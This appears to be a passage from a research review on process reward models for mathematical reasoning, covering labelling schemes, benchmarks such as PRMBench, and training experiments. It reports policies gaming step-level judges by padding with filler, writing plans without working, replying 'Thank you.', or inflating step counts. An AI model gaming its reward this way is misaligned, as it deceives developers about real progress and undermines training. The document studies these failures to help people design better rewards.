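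Another weakness of a success-probability score is that it assumes the solution will continue. If a policy writes "Let's solve this" and stops, its chance of a right answer is zero, but the judge may already have given the step 0.6. Cheng and colleagues blame a similar failure on the design of current judges, which receive only the steps so far and so cannot account for the policy stopping there. The fix is to score stopping as well.

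### Progress and the choice of reference policy

Progress scores remove the reward for padding. If we add them up over a solution, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

(Q_1 − Q_0) + (Q_2 − Q_1) + … + (Q_T − Q_(T−1)) = Q_T − Q_0.

Q_0 is the chance of success before the policy writes anything, and Q_T is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding a hundred empty steps in the middle changes neither value. This holds only if the developer scores the end of the solution. Otherwise, a policy that writes one empty step and stops gets a total of 0 when it should get −Q_0.

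Jia and colleagues prove a general version. For any reference policy, the expected total progress of the trained policy equals its expected outcome minus the reference policy's. The reference policy's expected outcome is constant, so the policy with the most expected progress also has the best expected outcome. The guarantee weakens as errors in the estimated scores grow and as solutions get longer.

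It might seem natural to use the policy itself as the reference, but its expected progress is then zero at every step. The chance of success at any point is, by definition, the average over the steps that the policy might write next. In the running example, the claim brings +0.15 with probability 0.8 and −0.6 with probability 0.2:

0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.

An empty step also scores 0, so the policy's typical claim scores no better than saying nothing. Training still favours the individual claims that turn out well, but an outcome reward already does this. Setlur and colleagues show that adding a reward for progress measured against the policy itself gives the same update as the outcome reward alone.

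A different reference policy changes the break-even confidence. Suppose the reference makes the right claim only 40% of the time at this point, and that the solution then succeeds with probability 0.75 after a right claim and 0 after a wrong one. The reference's chance of success before the claim is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the trained policy is right 80% of the time, its expected progress is

0.8 × (0.75 − 0.30) + 0.2 × (0 − 0.30) = 0.30.

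The claim now clearly scores higher than an empty step, and p* is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4, which equals the reference policy's chance of being right. But if the reference is right 90% of the time, p* is 0.9 and the same 80% claim earns −0.075. So a progress score can still reward a policy for holding back a claim if the reference is more accurate than the policy. If stopping counts as a step, though, a policy that holds back forever loses 0.675, the reference's entire chance of success.

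Progress is close to zero when the reference is so weak that it fails whatever the step contains, or so strong that it succeeds even after a wrong or irrelevant step. One way to adjust the strength is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt works. Setlur and colleagues give the chance of success as 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If a claim raises Q, the policy's own chance of success, from 0.60 to 0.75, progress is only 0.02 with K = 4, compared with 0.15 for a single attempt. On a harder problem, where the claim raises Q from 0.05 to 0.10, progress grows from 0.05 to 0.16. The best reference therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two.

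This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result that any reference will do. Their theorem is about which policy is best once training has found it, while the strength of the reference affects how much the scores help training get there.

### Does an outcome reward make the model commit?

The main objection is that developers rarely train on step scores alone. If they also reward correct final answers, a policy that never answers misses that reward, so it should commit in the end. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes the related conjecture that, when training rewards only final answers, guessing an answer and then checking it "strictly dominates giving up". Guessing does better because even a poor guess has some chance of being right.

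I think the objection is correct when the outcome reward is large enough, but "large enough" depends heavily on the problem. Take a perfect no-error judge with the minimum rule. A solution made only of empty steps earns 1 from the judge and nothing for its answer. A real attempt earns w × q + c on average, where w is the weight on a correct answer, q is the chance of a correct answer and c is the chance that every step is right. The attempt pays better if

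w > (1 − c) / q.

If the answer is right exactly when the reasoning is flawless, then c = q and the condition becomes w > (1 − q) / q.

| Chance of solving the problem | Outcome weight needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 4% | 24 |
| 1% | 99 |

On problems that the model solves at least half the time, an outcome reward as large as the maximum step reward is enough. On competition problems, that may be far too small. Tiwari and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy never exceeded about 4% accuracy on its training problems, which would require an outcome reward about 24 times the maximum step reward. They used no outcome reward, so their result doesn't refute the objection.

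A success-probability judge requires a much smaller outcome weight. If the reference policy is the model itself, an empty solution scores only q, the model's own chance of success, which is small on hard problems. An outcome weight of 1 then always makes a real attempt score at least as well, even if the judge gives it zero. But a weight of 1 no longer guarantees this if the reference is much stronger than the model. If the reference succeeds 60% of the time and the model 4% of the time, an empty solution scores 0.6 and the outcome weight may have to reach 15.

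These weights are averages over many attempts, but training uses only a few at a time. In GRPO, which compares several solutions to the same problem, the outcome reward matters only if some solutions succeed and others fail. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In those groups all eight outcome rewards are zero, so raising their weight has no effect and the step scores alone determine which solutions training favours.

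Even a large outcome reward may not lead the model to correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues report that when the reward included success-probability scores, policies learned to open every solution by rephrasing the problem. Correct solutions would have earned more reward, but the policies never recovered and found them during training.

Easy problems raise a different issue, because a model can often get the answer right without committing to the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model gets 72% of problems right when it writes out its working, which is free of errors 60% of the time, and 70% right when it writes a few empty steps and then the bare answer. With a perfect no-error judge and the minimum rule, the full solution scores 0.72w + 0.60 and the bare answer scores 0.70w + 0.70. The full solution scores higher only if the outcome weight w is above 5. The outcome reward therefore works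 best on problems of middling difficulty, where the model can often succeed but needs to write out its working to do so.

When step scores are summed, the policy can pad first and answer afterwards, collecting both rewards. Gao and colleagues weighted a correct answer at 5 and step scores at 1. At those weights, six empty steps scoring 0.95 each add 5.7, more than a correct answer does, and one of their trained policy's solutions collected a total of 146.42. A large outcome weight can stop the policy from sacrificing accuracy for extra steps, but no outcome weight removes the reward for adding them.

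How the developer combines the two rewards may matter more than their relative size. *H²R* (2026) counts the process score only if the final answer is right. An empty solution then scores zero, so any attempt with some chance of success does better on average, however small the outcome weight. The version with this gate scored 45.65%, compared with 39.13% for a plain weighted sum of the two rewards. Under the plain sum, 34.2% of incorrect responses had received high process scores. The gate does not stop padding before a correct answer if the process score is itself a sum. It also gives up the original reason for grading steps on hard problems, because if no solution in a group is correct, they all score zero, including those that made real progress.

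## How labels and benchmarks treat steps that only restate

The labels a real judge learned from largely determine whether it scores an empty step as highly as a correct claim. Two well-known labelling schemes have a separate category for steps that are true but add little. In both cases, the developers ended up counting those steps as correct.

### PRM800K's neutral label

Lightman and colleagues published their 800,000 step labels as the PRM800K dataset, and most of the later work in this section builds on it. They instructed annotators to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step had to meet the same conditions and also make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. Under these rules, "We need the number of divisors of 360" is neutral and "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 ×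 5" is positive. Read literally, the rules also make a correct but hard-to-verify calculation negative, which puts it below a restatement.

The neutral label covered more than restating. Elsewhere, the paper describes neutral steps as ambiguous ones, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The label let the team postpone deciding how to treat such steps until they used the judge.

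The trained judge gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative, so there are two ways to score it:

- neutral counts as positive: score = P(positive) + P(neutral)
- neutral counts as negative: score = P(positive)

The team tried both, with two aggregation rules, when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. The figures are the percentage of problems answered correctly.

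| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The test had 500 problems, so the best and worst results differ by only four problems. The team counted neutral steps as positive in the rest of the paper.

This comparison only tested choosing among finished solutions. In training, the same decision could matter a great deal. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

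| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score, neutral as positive | Score, neutral as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Correct claim | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Wrong claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If neutral counts as positive, the break-even confidence is 0.75 / 0.77, so a policy should restate unless it is at least 97% sure of its claim. If neutral counts as negative, the break-even confidence is 0.05 / 0.80, or about 6%, which is low enough to encourage wild guesses. The probabilities are invented, but the break-even confidence will differ similarly between the two rules for any judge that recognises restatements as neutral.

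### VersaPRM's OK label

*VersaPRM* extends process reward models to subjects such as law, biology and philosophy. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labels the steps, given the correct answer and definitions inspired by Lightman and colleagues' scheme. A GOOD step is correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. An OK step is correct and verifiable, but it may restate earlier information, offer encouragement such as "Good job!" or make only partial progress. A BAD step is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or likely to derail the solution.

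The judge never receives the OK label. The prompt requires only the position of the first BAD step, or −1 if there is none. The training data then labels every earlier step 1 and the BAD step −1, and omits any later steps, so a restatement gets the same label as a breakthrough. Of the 487,380 steps in the dataset, 440,217 (90%) are labeled 1.

The definition of "verifiable" creates a second problem because labellers must mark a step BAD if checking it takes "extensive effort", such as detailed calculations or obscure references. The true claim "there are 1,229 prime numbers below 10,000" would take hours to check by hand, so it gets the same label as a wrong count, while "Next we count the primes below 10,000" gets a 1.

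To see the effect on training, suppose the labeller marks a fraction h of true claims BAD because they are hard to check, and the judge reproduces these labels on average. With scores from 0 to 1, a true claim then earns 1 − h, a false claim earns 0 and an empty step earns 1. The break-even confidence is

p* = 1 / (1 − h).

If h is 10%, p* is 1.11, so a policy would lose by stating such a claim even if it were certain the claim was correct. The more ambitious the claims, the larger h is likely to be.

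The rule is reasonable because a judge that accepted claims nobody could check would reward bluffing. The prompt also attributes the difficulty to "poor explanation", so a policy could respond by splitting a large claim into smaller ones that are easy to check, which would be an improvement. But it could also leave the claim out, which takes less work. *VersaPRM* used the judge only to rank solutions and guide searches, so its experiments can't show which would happen.

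It is also unclear how often the labeller applied the rule. The team checked the labels for 30 questions by hand and agreed with them for 83% of the solutions labelled fully correct and 70% of those labelled as containing a BAD step. These rates do not distinguish false steps from true ones that were hard to check.

### How PRMBench tests for redundancy

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested directly whether judges notice steps that add nothing. Their benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o plant a particular kind of flaw in each. The flaws fall into three groups:

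- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular logic.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions, rules borrowed from the wrong domain, and errors stated with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and deceptive traps. It also includes a set of alternative correct solutions with no flaws at all.

GPT-4o was prompted to add redundancy by turning a chain of reasoning A → B into A → C → B, where C can be removed without affecting the solution. One original solution converts lire to dollars and calculates 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125. The altered version restates this step by adding "let's confirm the computation again" and repeating the division, and it later restates a multiplication in the same way.

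The score is the average of two F1 values, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising flawed steps. For flawed steps, F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are flawed with the share of flawed steps that the judge flags. Song and colleagues put random guessing at 50. In the redundancy test, about 2 steps in 15 are redundant, and a judge that flagged that proportion at random would score 50. A judge that never flagged anything would score about 46.5, because its F1 would be about 93 for good steps and zero for redundant ones.

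| Test | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Average of 4 prompted proprietary models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 50.4 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Soundness (average) | 60.0 | 73.9 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Sensitivity (average) | 69.7 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 86.0 |
| Overall | 57.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 83.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the strongest PRM overall. It beat the prompted proprietary models at finding unsound steps but did no better than chance at finding redundant ones. The set of flawless solutions inflates the sensitivity averages, because a judge that passes everything scores well on it. PRMs averaged 95.3 on that set, but only 54.4 on missing conditions and 59.5 on traps.

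The human scores are less certain than they appear. Three volunteers split the nine kinds of test among themselves, with 50 problems per kind, so the 80.2 for redundancy comes from one person's work on 50 problems.

### Which repeats count as redundant

Only the steps that GPT-4o changed or added can count as redundant in the benchmark, but the original solutions also contain many empty steps. The lire solution ends with "That's the final answer" and then "Right. So 1,000,000 lire is equivalent to $1250", although an earlier step already reached 1250. Another original solution includes "Now let's move to the second equation". A judge that flagged these lines would often be marked wrong, which may lower the scores of judges that are good at detecting empty steps.

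The instructions for prompted judges make this worse. They include a worked example, based on the same lire problem, that gives the closing sentence about $1250 the highest possible redundancy score. But the benchmark's explanation of the flaws planted in its version of the solution doesn't list that sentence as redundant. The verifier prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which also asks for separate validity and redundancy scores, is more lenient. Its example solution calculates a result of 120 and then adds "Therefore the answer is 120", and the sample output rates the second step as necessary. Either choice is defensible, since a final line that repeats the answer can help a reader, but judges following different examples will give different scores.

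The redundancy test also provides little evidence about deferring steps, since the published examples of planted steps all repeat or re-derive something. However, Song and colleagues print one solution with a deferring step among its original steps, along with the scores four judges gave it. The solution is to a problem that requires computing a product of four terms containing cosines.

| Step | ReasonEval-7B | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 thinking |
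|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites two of the cosines | 20.5 | 76.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Applies the difference of squares | 56.0 | 83.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Turns the result into sines | 63.5 | 80.4 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines" | 84.1 | 79.1 | 50 | 50 |

All four steps are correct. ReasonEval-7B gave the deferring step a higher validity score than any of the three steps that did the work, and Math-Shepherd scored all four about the same. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the deferring step less credit, though their scale ran from −100 to 100, so 50 is still a favourable score. One solution can't establish a pattern, but it shows that judges can score a deferring step at least as highly as steps that do the work.

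### Why some judges notice more repeats

The benchmark score hides two quite different abilities: catching redundant steps and leaving the other steps alone.

| Judge | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps wrongly flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 2.6% | 50.4 |
| Average of 14 PRMs | 17.9% | 14.5% | 50.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 33.5% | 57.0 |
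| Gemini 2.0 thinking | 47.1% | 9.1% | 68.5 |

The average PRM flagged redundant steps only slightly more often than other steps. GPT-4o caught most of the redundant steps but also flagged a third of the others. ReasonEval-7B had the highest redundancy score of any PRM, despite being much smaller than Qwen's 72-billion-parameter judge.

The likely reason is that it kept the neutral label. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained ReasonEval on PRM800K with all three classes and calculated two scores from them:

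- validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)
- redundancy = P(neutral)

The restatement in the invented example above would get 0.95 for validity and 0.80 for redundancy. Most PRMs output only one score, so they can flag a redundant step only by scoring it as if it were wrong. ReasonEval-7B scores validity and redundancy separately, so it can detect empty steps and still give one a validity score of 84.1.

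Xia and colleagues compared ReasonEval with Math-Shepherd, whose only labels are "correct" and "incorrect". They measured how often each judge ranks a redundant step above a non-redundant one, where 50% is chance. Math-Shepherd scored 53%, and the versions of ReasonEval scored between 67% and 72%. Xia and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Math-Shepherd's two labels. The test somewhat favoured ReasonEval, because the redundant steps came from PRM800K's test set, which has the same kind of labels ReasonEval was trained on.

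PRMBench results give this explanation mixed support. In an extension to physics, chemistry and biology, ReasonEval-7B scored 69 to 75 on redundancy, the 34-billion-parameter ReasonEval scored 63 to 69, and Qwen's large judge scored 42 to 45. On the original mathematics problems, however, the larger ReasonEval scored only 54.8, and ReasonEval-7B was below the PRM average on circular logic. Training on PRM800K does not by itself produce high redundancy scores, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B, another judge trained on it, scored 49.3.

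A more capable underlying model may not make a judge much better at detecting redundancy either. Xia and colleagues found that judges built on models that were better at mathematics were also better at finding errors, but they saw no such link between mathematical ability and detecting redundancy. They suggest that the developers of those models cared more about correct solutions than efficient ones.

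The prompted models also had the advantage of being asked for a redundancy score. Song and colleagues' prompt defined a scale from −1 for a critical step to +1 for one that could be left out, and included two worked examples. But asking isn't enough for a weak judge, since the open models averaged only 51.0 with the same prompt. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, flagged about 70% of steps whether or not they were redundant. These scores date from early 2025, and much stronger models are now available to prompt as judges.

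### Is a true but redundant step an error?

Someone could reasonably object that a judge trained to find errors should pass a redundant step. Repeating that 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125 is harmless, and the equation is still true. If the developer wanted a judge of correctness, flagging the repeat would be a mistake, and a low score for detecting redundancy would only show that the judge works as intended.

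That is a fair defence of the judges, but it doesn't make them safer to train on, since even a perfect no-error judge rewards empty steps. The benchmark helps to estimate how strongly a real judge does so. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 94.6% of redundant steps. In the test with planted false statements, it passed 49.4% of the false steps and 93.2% of the others. If a developer gave 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the break-even confidence would be

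p* = (0.946 − 0.494) / (0.932 − 0.494) = 1.03.

Correct steps did slightly better in the redundancy test, where 97.4% passed. Using that figure instead gives 0.94. Either way, a policy would have to be almost certain of a claim for stating it to score as well as repeating something. This estimate is rough because a real reward would use the judge's exact scores and a trained policy's empty steps may differ from GPT-4o's. Still, it is close to the 1 that a perfect no-error judge would give.

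The usual test of a PRM would not reveal this. Song and colleagues also had PRMs choose among eight finished solutions to each problem. For seven PRMs on two sets of competition-style problems, benchmark score had almost no relationship to success at choosing (rank correlation −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Math-Shepherd had the lowest benchmark score of the seven, 47.0, but chose correct answers slightly more often than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge (74.3% compared with 73.4%). With 13 PRMs and two easier sets of problems added, the correlation rose to 0.28, which is still weak.

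### Over-credited claims

Judges also pass many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, call this overcredit bias and trace it partly to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are. Standard training scores each step separately, so a judge can do well on such data by favouring the label "correct".

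They also show why these errors matter more than wrongly rejecting good work. Suppose a judge gives each solution a pass or a fail, and the developer picks one that passed. If a fraction p of solutions is right and the judge passes a fraction α of the wrong ones, but never rejects a right one, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of solutions grows. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, accuracy levels off at about 45%, however many solutions the policy writes. If the judge instead rejects some correct solutions but never passes a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

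Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is also called PRISM, but it is a different method from the one that gives neutral steps 0.5. It trains the judge on pairs of possible next steps and rewards it for ranking the better one higher. Applied to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge, it cut the share of flawed PRMBench steps that passed from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of good steps that passed also fell, from 95.4% to 87.3%. The overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. They also report PRMBench scores of 64.3 for ThinkPRM-7B and 50.5 for GenPRM-7B, two newer judges that write out their reasoning. These overall scores don't show whether any of the judges got better at spotting redundancy.

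Fixing only over-crediting could strengthen the incentive to avoid checkable claims, because wrong claims would pass less often. Suppose a policy's claim has an 80% chance of being correct, and empty steps pass as often as other good steps. With the original judge, the claim passes 0.8 × 95.4% + 0.2 × 69.3% = 90.2% of the time, 5.2 percentage points less often than an empty step. With PRISM, it passes 79.3% of the time, and the gap grows to 8.0 points. The gap would be smaller if PRISM also flagged more empty steps, which is possible because PRMBench counts redundant steps as flawed.

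Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each judge's scores. Using PRISM's scores raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school problems from 31.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose from 14.2% to 15.8% on one set of harder problems and fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on another. There was no general collapse in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how many empty steps came before the final answer.

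PRISM's method of building training pairs raises a more direct concern about postponing claims. To get more examples of bad steps, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong choice for an earlier point. In the paper's example, a solution to a quadratic equation gives the final root before the intermediate simplifications. The root may be correct, but it becomes a negative example because it comes too early. This could usefully discourage unsupported guesses, but it could also penalise a policy that can factorise the equation without writing out the steps and states the root immediately, even though a reader could check that root by substituting it into the equation.

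## What models learn when trained on step scores

In three experiments published between 2024 and 2026, policies trained on step scores ended up producing solutions made of filler, plans with no working shown, or a single sentence. The outcome depended largely on how the developers combined the scores.

### Adding up the scores

Gao and colleagues trained a policy from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their judge started from the same model and learned from hard labels. The policy's reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 if the final answer was correct.

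The first column of results gives accuracy when the policy always picks its most likely next token, and the second gives accuracy when it samples at random.

| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answers and step scores, 1 pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answers and normalised step scores, 2 passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
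| Correct answers and normalised step scores, 5 passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |

Adding step scores cut accuracy to 11.16%, less than half its level before training, and accuracy fell much further in later passes. Normalising the step scores delayed the collapse, so a developer who stopped after two passes would have missed it.

The solution that opens with "Understand pattern" was supposed to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on, but its high-scoring opening steps contain no numbers or formulas. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. The judge rated these much lower, between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still added to the solution's total score of 146.42. No step can score above 1, so reaching that total took more than 140 steps. A correct answer would have made up about 3% of it.

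The team also tested the reward without any training. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and lengthened it in three ways:

- adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end
- repeating a step from the middle
- repeating the final sentence, "The answer is: 110"

The first two changes raised the summed score far above the original solution's, even after subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. Averaging the score over the steps did not solve the problem for the third change, because enough copies of the final sentence pushed the average above the original's. The reward itself therefore gave padded solutions higher scores, so the policy's behaviour was not just an accident of one training run.

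### Plans without solutions

Cheng and colleagues used a stronger judge and stronger policies. Their judge was Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, it found errors slightly better than the best earlier open judge (F1 of 57.5 versus 56.5). But it scored 52.2, close to chance, on PRMBench's tests of redundancy and circular logic.

The team trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 MATH problems. Some runs used only step scores, while others also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. Both kinds of run collapsed at update 25 when the team summed the step scores. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

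The paper attributes this to summing the step scores, which credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one solution from training, the policy wrote three steps of thinking about a problem and then six steps of working, several of them wrong.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit under the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 1 | 0.97 | +2.54 |
| Thinking 2 | 0.75 | +1.57 |
| Thinking 3 | 0.99 | +0.82 |
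| Working 1 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| Working 2 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| Working 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| Working 4 | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| Working 5 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Working 6 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The judge correctly gave wrong steps negative scores, but the update still makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, including the first, which scored 0.90. After enough updates like this, the policy writes the thinking and leaves out the working. The example is simplified, since a real update also compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem.

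One of the resulting outputs responds to a request to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It has seven numbered steps with titles such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but it never computes anything or commits to a value for the sum, which is 12. Some steps do contain checkable claims, such as cot x = tan(90° − x), but these are identities that hold for any angle.

### From the minimum to "Thank you"

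The same team then replaced the sum with a rule that gives credit according to the worst step. Training stayed stable for much longer and the policy improved. The best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best checkpoint trained on correct answers alone. These figures don't include what happened later in each run.

At about update 270, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The team saw this kind of failure in every experiment that relied only on step scores with this rule.

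Cheng and colleagues blame the left-to-right design, because the judge scores "Thank you." without information that the response ends there. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a judge that just checks for errors would have no reason to give the response a low score even with that information. The phrase is also unlike the attempted solutions in PRM800K, so the judge's score for it may be close to arbitrary.

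The labels used to train the judge may affect how soon this happens. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a judge trained on PRM800K's correctness labels with one trained on the same solutions without them. Training a model against the judge that used labels quickly led to reward hacking. Failures still occurred with the other judge, but they were less frequent and usually less severe.

### One sentence with a perfect score

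Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students. They deliberately used step scores as the only reward and ran the experiment with two judges.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detects the first error, so the team used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with only one deferring step: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

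The other judge, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, and its score for the last step was the reward. This time the policy kept making claims, but its solutions became elaborate and wrong. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%.

To find out what the Skywork judge was rewarding, the team had solutions to new problems from the 2025 exam reworded without changing their mathematics. The original policy's solutions averaged 0.246, while the trained policy's averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after. The paper therefore attributes 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better mathematics can't explain most of it if accuracy barely changed.

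### What the judges respond to

Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Four of the edits leave the reasoning intact, so a good judge's scores should barely change. The other four create a mismatch, add a false assumption or remove the question, so the scores should drop a lot. The table gives the average change in score.

| Edit | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
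|---|---|---|
| Reword the step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The last row is the most relevant to empty steps. Removing the question lowered the Qwen judge's score by only 0.07 on average, but changing the question's numbers lowered it by 0.85, so the judge clearly uses the question when there is one. It probably detects contradictions, since changed numbers conflict with the working and a missing question does not. A judge that works this way has little basis for marking down a sentence that would fit any problem, like the one the policy learned to write.

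The row for unrelated questions is less reliable. According to the paper's text, the Skywork judge usually penalised the mismatch heavily and the Qwen judge mostly missed it, but the averages suggest the opposite. These tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork judge rather than the smaller one used for training.

### Changing the number of steps

Policies can also gain reward by changing how they divide a solution. In *ScalePRM*, a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasons for each step. The share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the policy's reward, and the judge's final verdict made up the other 60%. The policy learned to split simple operations into more steps, which the paper calls step inflation. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Both versions reached the same correct answer, but the longer one used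 a whole step to state that a number was written in base *b*.

If one step is wrong in each version, this raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group, so when every solution in a group receives the same verdict, even a small difference in the share of correct steps can determine which solution the update reinforces.

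A different formula in the same paper divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy responded by putting its whole solution in a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they compared each solution's step rewards with an average that put longer solutions at a disadvantage. Their code split solutions at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. One such solution gives the length of a line in a triangle as √545, when the correct length is 30. The solution makes many checkable claims, but the judge can score them only as one block.

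Repetition has appeared outside mathematics too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained models to compare two responses and explain which was better. Part of the reward measured how closely the model's criticisms matched those written by people. In long runs, the model repeated identical criticisms, and this part of the reward rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell. An earlier version of the reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the model covered, and the model wrote far too many criticisms in response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same behavior in general terms, saying that policies "farm" rewards by repeating early steps that earn partial credit.

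### Padding and avoidance

These failures are mainly padding, where the model adds empty steps to collect more reward, and avoidance, where it leaves out claims so that the judge can't mark them wrong. Padding usually makes solutions longer, while avoidance makes them shorter. The scoring rules largely explain which one appeared.

| Experiment | What the reward measured | What the policy wrote | Type |
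|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sum of step scores, plus correct answers | Over 140 steps, mostly filler | Padding |
| Cheng and colleagues, sum | Sum of no-error scores | Plans with no working | Both |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum | Worst no-error score | "Thank you." or nothing | Avoidance |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen judge | Worst no-error score | One announcement | Avoidance |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork judge | Chance of success at the last step | Elaborate wrong solutions | Neither |
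| *ScalePRM*, share of correct steps | Average, plus a final verdict | Trivial sub-steps | Close to padding |
| *ScalePRM*, divided by step count | Step rewards divided by step count, plus a final verdict | Everything in one step | Neither |

The strongest evidence that the rule matters comes from Cheng and colleagues, who changed the rule while keeping the same judge and policy. The policy produced plans at update 25 under the sum and almost no text at about update 270 under the minimum. The contrast between Tiwari and colleagues' two judges also fits the theory, since an announcement shouldn't raise a solution's estimated chance of success much. But those judges also differed in size and training, so the comparison can't show that the type of score caused the difference.

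Step inflation resembles padding, but many of the extra steps contain true claims. For example, "This simplifies to b + 7" is checkable, but a competent reader gains almost nothing from seeing it as a separate step. A developer who counted only checkable claims would miss this problem and might even see it as an improvement.

Rewarding correct answers works better against avoidance than against padding. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, training on the minimum step score became stable and average accuracy reached 53.3%. The same change did not delay the collapse when training on the sum of step scores. Gao and colleagues rewarded correct answers on every problem, but their model still padded its solutions, since a policy can pad and still answer correctly.

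Training could still collapse at some settings even when the minimum was combined with some known answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the automatic check for correct answers, and the policy learned to produce them within five updates. Giving these responses no reward for correctness helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition test could not detect.

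### Newer policies and written judgments

Most of these policies date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the judges output only a number. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* tests a newer policy and judge. The policy is Qwen3.5-9B, which edits film trailers over dozens of turns. The judge is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, and each turn's score is the average of three votes. A separate model graded the edits on the more open-ended tasks, sometimes alongside fixed checks, and fixed checks alone graded the rest.

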